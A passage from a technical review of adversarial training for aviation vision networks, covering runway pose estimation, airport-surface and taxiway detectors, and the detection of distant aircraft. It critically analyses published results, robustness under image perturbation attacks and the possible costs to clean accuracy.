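Suppose a feature is 2 on the clean image and 3 on the attacked one. With both scales at 1 and both shifts at 0, the loss is 1. Setting the adversarial shift to −1 reduces the loss to 0, as intended. But setting both scales to 0 and both shifts to the same value also gives a loss of 0 for every image, and the features then carry no information about the runway. Nothing in the formula rules this out because it doesn't use the labels, so training must also have used a loss that does. Li and colleagues mention cross-entropy as an example of a client's loss, but cross-entropy is normally used for choosing between classes, and their network is scored on continuous quantities such as distance and angle.

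### Results under attack

Li and colleagues tested the network on 2,221 synthetic images of runways at airports absent from the training set, and on 103 frames from videos of real landings. They altered every image with each of seven attacks, including FGSM and PGD, which gave 15,547 synthetic and 721 real attacked images. The average error was 19.5% on clean synthetic images and 26.3% on clean real ones. Averaged over the seven attacks, the error rose to 21.4% on synthetic images and 29.0% on real ones, increases of 1.9 and 2.7 points.

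They also removed parts of the method in turn and measured the error on attacked images:

| Attacked images in training | Federated learning | Scale-and-shift layers | Error, synthetic | Error, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 52.5% | 59.1% |
| Yes | No | No | 31.6% | 38.3% |
| No | Yes | No | 44.2% | 50.7% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 43.9% | 48.5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 34.8% | 42.6% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 21.4% | 29.0% |

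In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025), adding attacked images alone cut the synthetic error by 20.9 points, compared with 8.3 for federated learning, even though the paper credits federated learning with making runway detectors more robust. Some of the federated gain may come from more data, since Li and colleagues do not say whether the version without federated learning trained on one client's 2,800 images or on all 14,000.

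The complete method was less effective with a smaller network. With ViT-S/16, which has 22 million weights, its errors under attack were 26.6% on synthetic images and 35.8% on real ones. An aircraft whose computer can run only the smaller network would lose part of the benefit.

The small rise in error under attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The same attack algorithm produced the training and test images, which tends to overstate robustness. Li and colleagues don't report the perturbation budget or number of steps, so the strength of the attacks is unknown. DeepFool, another of the seven attacks, was designed to move an image from one class to another, and the study does not explain how it was adapted to a network that estimates distances and angles. Averaging over seven attacks can also hide a much more damaging one, which an attacker would choose. For example, six attacks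 at 19.5% and one at 32.8% would average 21.4%.

The reporting also has inconsistencies. In a comparison of normalisation methods, the chosen pair has an error of 23.4% over all 16,268 attacked images, but the separate synthetic and real results imply an overall error of 21.7%. The learning rate was scheduled to fall at epochs 500 and 1,000, but the run lasted only 300 epochs. Neither problem undermines a drop from 43.9% to 21.4%, but they are a reason to give little weight to differences of one or two percentage points.

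### What the error percentage measures

The network's "detection error" is the average of the errors in six quantities: distance along the approach, vertical and lateral path angle, yaw, pitch and roll. It cannot be compared with mAP. Li and colleagues include pictures in which the adversarially trained network draws better boxes around runways in images attacked with FGSM, but they report no overlap or mAP for those boxes.

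They also do not say what the percentages are relative to. It can hardly be the true value, because an aircraft lined up with the runway has a true yaw near zero, and an error of a tenth of a degree could then count as 100%. The percentages may be relative to the range that LARD allows for each quantity. In that case, since the lateral path angle runs from −4° to 4°, an error of 19.5% would be about 1.6°, which at 3 nautical miles would put the aircraft some 150 m to one side of its true position. The distance error would be about 1 km.

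Even with a known scale, the 19.5% average would not show which of the six quantities was wrong. A network with no error in five of them and 117% error in the sixth would have the same average. An error in lateral position matters more for a landing than an equal percentage error in pitch, which other instruments on the aircraft already measure.

The results on real images are also less trustworthy than the synthetic results. Ducoffe and colleagues took the real frames from online videos that had no record of the aircraft's position or description of the camera, and labelled only the four runway corners by hand. Li and colleagues do not explain where they obtained the true distance and angles for the 103 frames. The 721 attacked images are seven versions of those same frames, so they add little variety.

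Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, report a position error that is easier to interpret. They trained YOLOv8-Pose to find the four runway corners in images from LARD 2.0, then calculated the aircraft's position from those corners. On 1,000 unaltered images, the median error was 5.9%, or about 201 m. Using the true corners instead reduced it to 2.2%, or about 70 m, so most of the error came from the detector. This ordinary detector's 5.9% is a median and covers position alone, so it isn't directly comparable with the Lancaster network's error, which is about three times as large.

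### The missing result on clean images

To find what adversarial training costs, one would train the same network with and without attacked images and test both versions on clean images. Li and colleagues report three of the four results that a full comparison needs:

| Training | Error on clean images (synthetic / real) | Error on attacked images (synthetic / real) |
|---|---|---|
| Without attacked images | not reported | 43.9% / 48.5% |
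| With attacked images | 19.5% / 26.3% | 21.4% / 29.0% |

Adversarial training would have lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points if the missing synthetic result were 17%, and raised it by 3.5 points if the result were 23%. Both are plausible, since Zhang and Wang's detector lost accuracy on clean images while Det-AdvProp gained a little. The 1.9-point difference between clean and attacked images can't replace the missing result, because it measures the harm that attacks still do after training.

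The study's comparison with other methods doesn't show how training on attacked images affected clean accuracy either. The Lancaster network had an error of 19.5% on clean synthetic images, lower than all eight other methods. The best of those, CS-ResNet, had an error of 22.8%, but it was designed to find runways in radar images, and another was built to judge visibility in pictures of airports. The Lancaster network's lead may come from its much larger size and its pre-training on roads, and it could have been larger still without the attacked images.

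### The accuracy a robust detector would have to match

Searches found no adversarially trained YOLO runway detectors from 2025 or 2026. Bougacha and colleagues, reviewing work that builds on LARD, list only one adversarially trained system, the Lancaster one. Recent work at Airbus deals with ordinary disturbances instead. For *Keyline Detection with YOLO* (2026), Fritsch, Rügamer and Klushyn trained on 6,730 real approach images from 95 airports. They used random changes of colour and contrast, blur, shadows and blanked-out patches, but no adversarial examples. Theau and Ducoffe searched for the camera roll and contrast change that most disrupted their detector. They argue that a landing system needs to withstand plausible changes like these more than abstract pixel noise.

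The best current baseline comes from LARD 2.0, a dataset of about 110,000 images from five image generators, with separate airports for training and testing. An ordinary YOLOv8 trained by Bougacha and colleagues scored 69.7 on mAP.5:.95 and 96.7 on mAP.5. The second score is so close to the maximum that it could hide a loss of accuracy. If adversarial training made a detector's boxes slightly looser, it might still score 96.7 on mAP.5 but lose several points on the stricter mAP.5:.95, and the next stage of the landing system would then receive a badly cropped runway.

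Changes to the training labels can shift these scores as much as a defence might. Bougacha and colleagues trained a second YOLOv8 to also detect runways just outside the permitted approach cone. On runways inside the cone, its mAP.5:.95 was 62.7, seven points lower than the first model's, because the extra runways it found counted as false alarms. Any test of adversarial training on LARD 2.0 would have to use the same labels for the standard and adversarially trained detectors.

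Adversarial training lowered the clean scores of general-purpose detectors by 3% to 33%. The same relative drop would take the runway detector's clean score from 69.7 to between 46.7 and 67.6, but nobody has tested whether runway detectors lose as much.

Bougacha and colleagues leave results by distance to future work, but Li, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *YOLO-RWY*, provide them for the first LARD dataset. This is a different group from the Lancaster one. YOLO-RWY modifies YOLOv8n, the smallest YOLOv8, to combine features at different scales better, and trains it with random noise, blur and simulated weather. Both detectors learned only from synthetic images. On synthetic test images, YOLO-RWY scored 76.0 on mAP.5:.95 and YOLOv8n 75.4. On real images, they scored 57.8 and 54.5, and both did much worse further from the runway:

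| Test images | Range | YOLOv8n | YOLO-RWY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0–0.5 nautical miles | 89.7 | 84.7 |
| Synthetic | 1.0–1.5 nautical miles | 70.4 | 77.0 |
| Synthetic | 2.5–3.0 nautical miles | 57.7 | 66.8 |
| Real | 0–10 s before landing | 76.0 | 84.2 |
| Real | 10–20 s | 59.9 | 77.8 |
| Real | 20–40 s | 40.9 | 62.0 |
| Real | 40–80 s | 25.2 | 46.4 |
| Real | 80–160 s | 4.1 | 30.4 |

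An airliner approaching at a typical 70 metres per second is 5.6 km from touchdown 80 seconds before landing. Beyond that distance, ordinary YOLOv8n has almost no accuracy to lose. A loss of accuracy would probably do the most harm between 40 and 80 seconds before landing, because the detector finds some runways in that range but places few of its boxes precisely.

YOLO-RWY's scores in the table may be too favourable. It beats YOLOv8n by 8 to 26 points in every range of real images, but by only 3.3 points on the real images as a whole. The tests by range may have used larger images. Enlarging the test images from 640 to 1,280 pixels raised YOLO-RWY's overall score on real images from 57.8 to 70.7 without retraining, which would fit the scores by range much better. However, the study reports using 640 pixels for the tests by range, so this explanation is unconfirmed and the YOLOv8n column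 is the safer baseline.

The random image alterations in YOLO-RWY's training resemble adversarial training but are milder, because they are not chosen to be as harmful as possible. Applied to plain YOLOv8n with a probability of 5%, they lowered the score on synthetic images from 75.4 to 74.9 and raised the score on real images from 54.5 to 56.3. Adversarial training could likewise lower accuracy on images that resemble the training set and still raise it on real ones, so testing only on synthetic images might misrepresent its effect on accuracy. *YOLO-RWY* reports no scores under attack.

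These scores also include boxes with confidence as low as 0.001, whereas Theau and Ducoffe discard any below 0.25. Adversarial training may lower confidence, as it did in the comparison by Dong and colleagues, so a fair test would also report the share of runways found at each distance with the confidence threshold used in service.

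## What has been measured on taxiways and airport surfaces?

Tang and Li made the comparison for the airport surface that is missing from the runway study. They trained the same detector with and without attacked images and tested both versions on clean images. On mAP.5, the adversarially trained version scored 0.4 to 4.7 points higher in three of four comparisons and 1.3 points lower in the other. However, two of the comparisons use satellite images, and the other two draw on only 143 frames of airport video.

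### Training with one step on the location loss

The detector is YOLOv5s, a small YOLO model. Tang and Li also built a version that adds a graph block, ViGE (Vision GNN-Edge). An ordinary convolution combines each cell of the network's internal feature map with the cells next to it. For each cell, ViGE ranks the other cells by distance, takes every third one until it has 12, and combines their features with the distance and direction to each.

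Adversarial training adds a second pass through the detector for each batch:

1. The algorithm runs the detector on the clean images and computes the usual loss.
2. It computes the gradient of the location loss alone and moves every pixel one step in the direction that raises that loss.
3. It runs the same detector on the altered images, with the original boxes and classes as the correct answers.
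4. It adds the two losses, giving the altered images a weight of 0.2, and adjusts the detector's weights.

The total loss is therefore

$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + 0.2\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Altered images receive one sixth of the total weight, which corresponds to an α of about 0.17 in the mixed loss, compared with 0.5 for equal weighting.

Tang and Li do not give the size of the perturbation in their text or results tables. They use ε for both the size of each step and the limit on the total change, and say only that a small enough step is invisible to people. Their attack formula comes from Chen and colleagues, who used budgets of no more than 3 grey levels, so Tang and Li's budget may have been similar. Without the value, nobody can repeat the experiment exactly or compare its robust accuracy with results at a budget of 8.

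### Results on satellite pictures and airport video

In their main robustness test, Tang and Li attacked the location loss again, this time with five PGD steps. The detectors were not trained against attacks on the class or objectness loss, and such attacks might do more damage.

Their larger dataset, LEVIR, has about 3,800 overhead pictures from Google Earth, with labels for aircraft, ships and oil tanks. They took the airport frames from public internet videos and labelled the aircraft and vehicles by hand. In the table, each pair of scores runs from ordinary to adversarial training:

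| Detector | Images | Clean mAP.5 | mAP.5 under PGD-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | LEVIR | 93.7 → 94.3 | 49.2 → 76.0 |
| YOLOv5s with ViGE | LEVIR | 95.8 → 94.5 | 48.6 → 77.3 |
| YOLOv5s | Airport video | 78.6 → 83.3 | 31.5 → 45.7 |
| YOLOv5s with ViGE | Airport video | 83.2 → 83.6 | 20.3 → 50.8 |

On LEVIR, adversarial training removed the graph block's advantage on clean images. The ViGE version's lead over plain YOLOv5s shrank from 2.1 points to 0.2. On the stricter mAP.5:.95, plain YOLOv5s rose from 68.4 to 71.8, while the ViGE version fell from 73.7 to 71.7, a relative loss of about 3%.

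Attacks on the location loss shift and stretch boxes, so the harm that remains after adversarial training is also greater on the stricter score, mAP.5:.95. On LEVIR, the attack cut the adversarially trained plain YOLOv5s's mAP.5 by 19% and its mAP.5:.95 by 43%, from 71.8 to 40.6. On airport video, the trained detector's mAP.5:.95 fell from 38.4 to 12.5 under attack.

Tang and Li conclude that graph blocks make a detector more vulnerable. Their airport results support this, since the attack reduced the ordinary YOLOv5s score by 60% and the ordinary ViGE score by 76%. On LEVIR the reductions were 47% and 49%, a difference too small to support the claim.

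Only the ViGE detector on LEVIR was also tested with a ten-step attack. Doubling the steps from five to ten lowered the ordinary version's score from 48.6 to 32.0 and the adversarially trained version's from 77.3 to 68.3. The nine-point drop suggests that the five-step score overstates the trained detector's robustness, and more steps might lower the score further.

The ten-step test includes a second trained detector, labelled 0.1 rather than the main detector's 0.2. The labels are unexplained but probably give the weight on the altered images. If so, halving the weight made little difference. The detector labelled 0.1 scored 94.3 on clean images, 76.4 in the five-step test and 66.7 in the ten-step test.

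### Why clean accuracy could rise

Tang and Li attribute the gain to data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training images to make the training set more varied. Augmentation helps most when images are scarce. Tang and Li trained every detector from random weights, on about 3,000 LEVIR images or 114 airport frames. Plain YOLOv5s gained 0.6 points on the larger set and 4.7 on the smaller. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their single-class tests.

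The adversarial training was also mild, with a single-step attack and five sixths of the loss weight on clean images. Attacking the location loss may have helped a little to preserve clean accuracy, since Zhang and Wang's detector lost less of it when trained against that attack than against their others. Its clean accuracy still fell a lot, however, so the low weight on adversarial images and perhaps a small perturbation budget probably matter more.

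Training a detector on images with random noise of the same size could separate these explanations, because it would show whether the clean gain depends on attacks at all. Tang and Li report no such test. If random noise raised the airport score just as much, a developer who cared only about clean accuracy could skip the gradient computation. Tang and Li also joined four training images into one throughout, so that objects appear smaller, and the adversarial images produced a further gain beyond this augmentation.

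### What 143 frames can show

An 8:1:1 split of the airport set leaves about 14 frames for testing. The full set contains 187 aircraft and 56 vehicles, so an average test split has about 19 aircraft and six vehicles. mAP weights the two classes equally, so detecting one more vehicle, with no false alarm ranked above it, adds about 17 points to the vehicle score and about eight to mAP.5, which is more than the 4.7-point gain.

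Tang and Li split the data at random three times. If their scores are averages over the three splits, one vehicle accounts for nearly three points, and the gain is still equivalent to fewer than two vehicles. They report no spread for the adversarially trained detectors. For ordinary YOLOv5s, they report 76.8 ± 2.4 in a separate table and 78.6 in the robustness test. The other detectors' scores also differ slightly between the two tables, which suggests that the tables come from separate runs.

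They also tested two sets of weights for each detector on the test images, the set that did best on the validation images and the final set from training, and recorded the higher score. Choosing the higher score tends to raise every result, and it adds more chance variation when the test set is so small.

The frames vary less than one would expect from their number. Tang and Li kept every fifth frame of each video, so at 25 frames per second neighbouring images are a fifth of a second apart. They kept each video within one part of the split, which prevents near-copies of training frames from reaching the test set but means that 14 test frames may show only a few scenes. They also shrank each frame from 1920 by 1080 pixels to fit within 512 by 512 before detection, so a vehicle 40 pixels wide became about 11 pixels wide.

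The gains under attack, 14 points for plain YOLOv5s and 30 for ViGE, are easier to believe, although their exact size is uncertain. The clean airport results rule out the kind of collapse Zhang and Wang saw, at least with an attack this mild, but they are not enough to tell a small gain from a small loss.

### Networks that follow the taxiway centreline

TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for following the taxiway centreline, uses a picture from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes how a controller uses these estimates to steer, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture.

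*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives one such steering rule:

$$\phi = -0.74\,p - 0.44\,\theta$$

Here p is the estimated distance from the line, θ is the estimated heading error and φ is the steering angle. If the aircraft is 2 m to one side of the line and points 5° away from it, the rule steers it back by 3.7°. If the network wrongly estimates zero for both, the aircraft does not turn back.

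Such a network has no confidence threshold to filter its outputs, so it produces an estimate for every image, including bad ones. The version that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed had average errors of about 1.2 m and 7.9° on 11,108 images. Under the rule above, these errors would change the steering by 0.9° and 3.5° respectively. The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy would appear in these averages, or in how well the aircraft keeps to the line, so it could not be compared with a change in mAP.

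### Stress tests on taxiing

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, looked for small image changes that would steer a simulated aircraft off the taxiway. Their network is much smaller than Boeing's and uses images shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. Once a second, a search algorithm chose how far the pixels could change and which way to push the aircraft. A verification program then computed the pixel changes that would move the rudder most.

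The search found no way to take the aircraft more than 10 m from the centreline when pixel values could change by up to 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7 grey levels. It succeeded after 26 pictures when the limit was 0.028, and after 11 when it was 0.040, or about 10 levels. Random changes had much less effect. Julian and colleagues tried 5,000 random patterns for each picture at a limit of 0.035 and kept the most harmful, but the aircraft never strayed more than 5 m. Training this network on random noise would therefore omit the most harmful changes.

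The successful sequence at 0.035 first turned the aircraft right, then sharply left across a gap between two centreline dashes. When the aircraft started elsewhere and crossed at a painted dash, the same policy failed to push it off. Adversarial training on single pictures would not train the network on such sequences directly, but it could still help by making the estimate from each picture harder to shift. Julian and colleagues leave improving the network's robustness for future work.

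Random noise can still matter when the requirement is tighter. In *SAVER* (2024), TaxiNet started 5 m from the centreline and taxied for 100 m with noise added to every image. It could not meet the requirement of bringing the aircraft within 1 m of the line with 90% likelihood. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues used formal methods to check an Airbus image classifier against noise and changes in brightness and contrast. These tests measure a network's robustness without changing its weights.

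### Retraining on failures found in simulation

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) changed TaxiNet's weights. They ran TaxiNet about 4,000 times in the X-Plane flight simulator, varying the aircraft's starting position, the time of day, cloud and rain. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

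It often failed in the early morning, where another runway crossed its own, and on clear afternoons when its shadow entered the picture. With shadows switched off in the simulator, the afternoon swings in performance disappeared. When Fremont and colleagues gave the controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, all the failed runs they repeated succeeded, so the network was at fault. They then trained new versions on the same number of images as the original:

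| Training images | Runs meeting the requirement | Runs leaving the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, random conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images near the runway start and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from more varied images. Focusing the retraining on places where the network had failed added a few points, but that network did worse along the rest of the runway than the other retrained versions.

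In a further experiment, which showed a larger loss, Fremont and colleagues took the network that met the requirement in 82% of runs and continued its training with 20% more images. The share rose to 85% when the extra images came from random conditions, stayed at 82% when they came from conditions where the network tended to fail, and fell to 73% when they showed only the runway crossing. Adversarial training carries a similar risk because it also gives extra weight to cases the network gets wrong. But the extra images were ordinary simulated views, not pixel-level adversarial examples, which Fremont and colleagues consider less likely to arise in the real world.

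Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, found failures by computing which starting positions, headings and light conditions would lead the aircraft off the runway. This took about 15 hours, compared with an estimated 70 days to simulate every case. In one case, TaxiNet mistook a bright side marking for the centreline in the morning and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dim to cause this error, and the aircraft stayed on the runway. The researchers retrained the network on such failures and report that it became resistant to those they had found. They warn that retraining can create new failures, so the search has to be repeated.

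### Adversarial scenes instead of altered pixels

The closest work to adversarial training of a centreline network is by Agarwal and Chinchali (2022), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control*. They used gradients to make harmful images and kept the correct labels, but set no limit on how far a pixel could change. Their method relies on a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, here 500, and rebuilds an image from them. It has five steps:

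1. Train the VAE on runway images from several times of day and kinds of weather, including night.
2. Train the position network on afternoon images only.
3. Take an afternoon image and change its 500 numbers over 15 gradient steps, so that the rebuilt image leads the controller to a costlier path.
4. Keep the costliest version and label it with the aircraft's original position, which has not changed.
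5. Retrain the position network on the afternoon images and the new ones together.

In step 3, the algorithm minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -J(\bar v) + \kappa\,\lVert v-\bar v\rVert_2^2$$

where v is the original list of numbers, v̄ the changed one, J the control cost and κ a weight, set to 100. The control cost combines the aircraft's deviation from its planned path with the steering and acceleration it uses. Suppose that one change raises J by 4 at a squared distance of 0.02. The penalty is 2, so the loss falls by 2. Another change raises J by 6 at a squared distance of 0.08. Its penalty is 8, so the loss rises by 2 and the algorithm prefers the smaller change. The resulting images often blurred the centreline, as fog would, or resembled night.

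On ordinary test images, the retrained network did about as well as the original and slightly worse than a network trained with random changes to brightness, contrast and similar properties. On real X-Plane night images, the retrained network's average control cost was 36.2% lower than that of the network trained with random changes, and its error in position and heading was 89.2% lower.

The night result probably overstates the benefit. The VAE had been trained on night images, so it could give the position network, which had not, night-like scenes that random alterations of afternoon images could hardly produce. Agarwal and Chinchali acknowledge this limitation. They also made all the attacked images before retraining, so the attacks did not adapt as the network changed, and they report no tests with FGSM or PGD.

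No published study appears to have trained a taxiway centreline network on FGSM or PGD images. More recent taxiing work uses other training methods. The network in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) was trained on images with random flips, colour changes and slight noise, while *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) trains the controller itself to meet a safety guarantee.

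## Are small, distant aircraft missed more often?

Nobody appears to have published an adversarially trained detector for aircraft in flight, so the effect of this training on detecting distant aircraft is unknown. Recent work on drone detection doesn't measure it either. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025) describes attacks on networks that recognise drones from radio signals, and proposes adversarial training only as a future defence. Tests of ordinary camera detectors do show that accuracy falls quickly with distance, leaving little room for a defence to lower it further.

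### How ordinary detectors perform at a distance

Smyers and colleagues tested their ordinary YOLOv8 on 7,200 simulated images from AVOIDDS. It missed about one intruder in 60 within 150 m, but nearly one in five beyond 500 m:

| Range | Test images | Recall | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–150 m | 856 | 98.3% | 97.9 |
| 150–500 m | 3,629 | 96.0% | 94.2 |
| Over 500 m | 2,715 | 81.8% | 71.4 |
| All | 7,200 | 90.7% | 86.6 |

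The detector found 98.8% of Boeing 737s but only 84.4% of Cessna Skyhawks, although the 737s were about 200 m further away on average. Few of the aircraft were very distant. The formula that Smyers and colleagues used to choose distances puts about 7% of aircraft beyond 1 km and about 0.1% beyond 2 km.

Ghosh, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *AirTrack*, used real flight images from Amazon's Airborne Object Tracking dataset. Its aircraft are typically 600 to 2,000 m away, and the smallest cover only four pixels. The AirTrack system has five stages:

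1. Align two successive frames so that the background stays still and a moving aircraft stands out.
2. Search the full image, 2448 by 2048 pixels, for points that could be the centre of an aircraft.
3. Examine small crops around the four most likely points with a second detector.
4. Reject false alarms with a separate classifier.
5. Link the remaining detections from frame to frame into tracks.

At a confidence threshold of 0.5, AirTrack detected 46% of the aircraft in the test images, compared with 33% for YOLOv5 with a simple tracker. Most of its misses were at long range, since recall stayed above 95% out to 700 m. Recall was also lower for aircraft below the horizon (36%) than for those above it (59%), because the ground behind them is cluttered.

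Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating ViSafe*, added several cameras and an avoidance controller to AirTrack. From AirTrack's earlier results with a Bell 407 helicopter, they calculated that an aircraft must measure at least 14 pixels across its frontal diagonal to have a 95% chance of being tracked. With their cameras, the maximum range for this is 163.2 times the diagonal, or 287 m for a six-rotor drone and 525 m for a larger winged drone. At the closing speeds in their head-on flight tests, 20 and 40 metres per second respectively, these ranges allow at most 14.4 and 13.1 seconds to react.

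Those ranges may be too long. They imply a focal length of about 2,285 pixels, which matches the cameras' 48° vertical field of view only if the image is about 2,048 pixels high. ViSafe's network processed images 1,024 pixels high, so an aircraft at the stated range would measure 7 pixels across. If the network needed 14 pixels, the ranges and reaction times would be half as long.

Kapoor and colleagues also ran 12,000 simulated encounters, all of which would have brought the two aircraft unsafely close without an avoidance manoeuvre. With ViSafe, the aircraft still came unsafely close in 10% of encounters when the intruder was above the horizon and in 91% when it was below. They blame the fast-changing background, which breaks up the tracks, and shortcuts that the network learned from its training data.

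### How much range a defence could cost

Ghosh and colleagues compare AirTrack with the 2020 edition of ASTM F3442/F3442M, a detect-and-avoid standard for drones up to 25 feet across that fly below 100 knots. As they describe it, the system must track an intruder with a probability of at least 95% at a range that depends on how fast the drone flies and turns. The estimated range must also be within 15% of the true range. The standard does not define how to calculate the tracking probability, so they use recall.

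| Drone's speed | Turn rate | Required range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 knots | 63.05° per second | 1,222 m |
| 60 knots | 10.51° per second | 963 m |
| 60 knots | 31.53° per second | 703 m |
| 90 knots | 7.01° per second | 1,018 m |
| 90 knots | 21.02° per second | 666 m |

AirTrack's 700 m range meets the requirement in the last row with 34 m (about 5%) to spare, but meets the 703 m requirement only with rounding. If adversarial training raised the smallest size the detector reliably finds from 14 to 15 pixels, the range would fall to about 653 m and AirTrack would meet none of these requirements. A loss too small to notice in most benchmark results could therefore determine whether a drone may rely on the system.

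### Why training could suppress faint aircraft

There is a theoretical reason to expect such a loss, although no experiment appears to have tested it. An attack can brighten a dark aircraft by ε and darken the sky around it by ε, which closes any gap between them of up to 2ε, or 16 grey levels when ε is 8. For example, if the aircraft has a value of 112 and the sky 126, the attack can set both to 119 and the aircraft disappears.

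Haze lowers a distant aircraft's contrast with the sky, and so does blending, which happens when thin parts fill only part of a pixel. If haze halves the contrast every kilometre, an aircraft that differs from the sky by 100 grey levels at close range differs by 25 at 2 km and by 16 at about 2.6 km. With a focal length of 2,625 pixels, one pixel covers 76 cm at 2 km, so a wing 20 cm thick seen from the front fills about a quarter of it. Blending then reduces a difference of 100 levels to 26, even in clear air.

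If adding a faint aircraft to a picture of empty sky changes no pixel by more than 16 levels, a picture halfway between the two is within 8 levels of both. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 levels can turn either original into the halfway picture, and whatever the detector reports for it will be wrong for one of them. No detector can therefore resist both an attack that hides the aircraft and one that fabricates it, but adversarial training with a budget of 8 levels still penalises both errors.

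Empty sky is much more common than faint aircraft, so the easiest compromise is to report nothing. Suppose that 2% of the image patches that look alike carry the label "aircraft". If the detector gives them all a score s, its average objectness loss is

$$L(s) = -0.02\,\ln s - 0.98\,\ln(1-s)$$

This is lowest at s = 0.02, far below any useful confidence threshold. If the detector also scores faint aircraft this low in unaltered images, it will miss them there too.

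That last step doesn't have to follow, because a detector could be right about both original pictures and wrong only about the halfway one. But adversarial training rewards the detector for giving the same answer to every picture within the budget, which makes it harder to separate a faint aircraft from empty sky.

The argument depends more on contrast than on size. A detector can reduce the effect of random noise by averaging over many pixels, so noise hides large objects less easily than small ones. Averaging doesn't help against an attack that brightens every pixel of the aircraft at once. A large aircraft in thick haze would be just as easy to hide as a small one, but a nearby aircraft usually has shadows, windows or engine inlets with enough contrast to remain visible.

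### Why the loss might be smaller

A smaller budget is the simplest remedy. At a budget of 1, which Chen and colleagues used for EfficientDet, an attack can erase a difference of at most two grey levels. In the haze example, the aircraft would remain visible out to about 5.6 km instead of 2.6 km. However, the detector would have trained only against very weak attacks.

Developers could also vary the budget within an image, for example by limiting changes around a faint aircraft to a quarter of its contrast with the sky. The attack could then reduce the contrast by at most half, so the labeled aircraft would still be visible. This would preserve a useful training signal, but it would not prepare the detector for an attacker who exceeds that limit.

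Giving small objects more weight in the loss could help if the detector misses them because large objects dominate training. It could not recover an aircraft that the attack has erased, and it might teach the detector to report aircraft in empty sky. AirTrack's focal loss carries a similar risk because it gives more weight to objects that the detector scores badly. If the weight is the square of 1 minus the score, an aircraft with a score of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.81 and one with a score of 0.9 gets 0.01. This helps the detector learn from aircraft that are visible but difficult to detect, but an erased aircraft would also receive one of the largest weights in the batch.

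The choice of attack also matters. Tang and Li trained their airport detector against attacks on the location loss, which do not aim to lower confidence scores. Such training may do less harm to the detection of faint targets. It may also protect them less, because the detector uses scores to decide which boxes to keep, and Dong and colleagues found that attacks raised the class loss far more than the location loss.

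Motion offers some protection when an attack alters only one frame. AirTrack compares two aligned frames, so an aircraft hidden in one may still show in the other. An attacker who can alter both frames could hide the aircraft in both, and adversarial training would have to include such attacks to prepare the detector for them.

As a quick first test, researchers could compare a detector's small-object scores before and after adversarial training. COCO's standard scoring has a separate category for objects with an area below 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. The score would be only a rough guide to distant aircraft, since they can be much smaller than this limit. An intruder of 14 by 5 pixels, for example, has an area of 70 pixels.

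### What happened when a drone detector trained on fog

Fog training offers a loose comparison because fog also removes contrast while the labels stay the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained two versions of YOLOv5m to find drones in video from a ground camera, one on clear images and one on an equal mix of clear and artificially fogged images. On clear test images, fog training lowered mAP.5:.95 by about 9%, from 56.7 to 51.5.

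The score for small drones fell the most, from 52.8 to 44.8 (15%), compared with 7% for medium drones and 8% for large ones. These figures come from one training run of each version, so the difference could partly be chance. "Small" here means under 50 pixels across, and only 27 of the dataset's 280,067 labelled examples are drones smaller than 10 pixels.

The fog formula mixes each pixel of the clear image J with a uniform grey A:

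$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t)$$

Fog multiplies the difference in grey level between drone and sky by a factor t. For images 1,920 pixels wide, the study's settings give t = 0.11 at the centre in the lightest fog and 0.002 in the heaviest. A difference of 100 grey levels therefore becomes 11 in the lightest fog and 0.2 in the heaviest, where rounding to whole grey levels may remove it. The fog-trained detector thus had to learn from some images in which the drone was almost or completely invisible. By the contrast argument, adversarial training should create a similar problem.

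On clear images, recall fell from 91.9% to 89.6% and precision from 97.1% to 94.6%, so the detector missed more drones and raised more false alarms. However, fog training differs from adversarial training because fog fades the whole scene, while adversarial changes are chosen to mislead the detector as much as possible and can add false patterns to the sky.

Levy Birkental and colleagues found no evidence that fog itself harms detection of small drones more than large ones. But they compared clear images with the heaviest fog, in which the clear-trained detector lost at least 96% of its score for every size, leaving little to compare. In the lightest fog, it lost 52% of its score for small drones and 24% for large ones. The lightest fog is closer to the conditions in which a lost detection would matter, though this result also comes from a single run.

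The detector trained on clear images failed mainly because of low confidence. As the fog thickened, drones' confidence scores fell below the threshold, while the remaining boxes overlapped the true ones by about 75% on average. That average counts only boxes with at least 50% overlap, so it may leave out some badly placed ones. If adversarial training lowers confidence in a similar way, distant aircraft would be missed first, because their scores start closest to the threshold.

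### How a few pixels become seconds

An aircraft's width in the image is

$$w = \frac{f\,b}{R}$$

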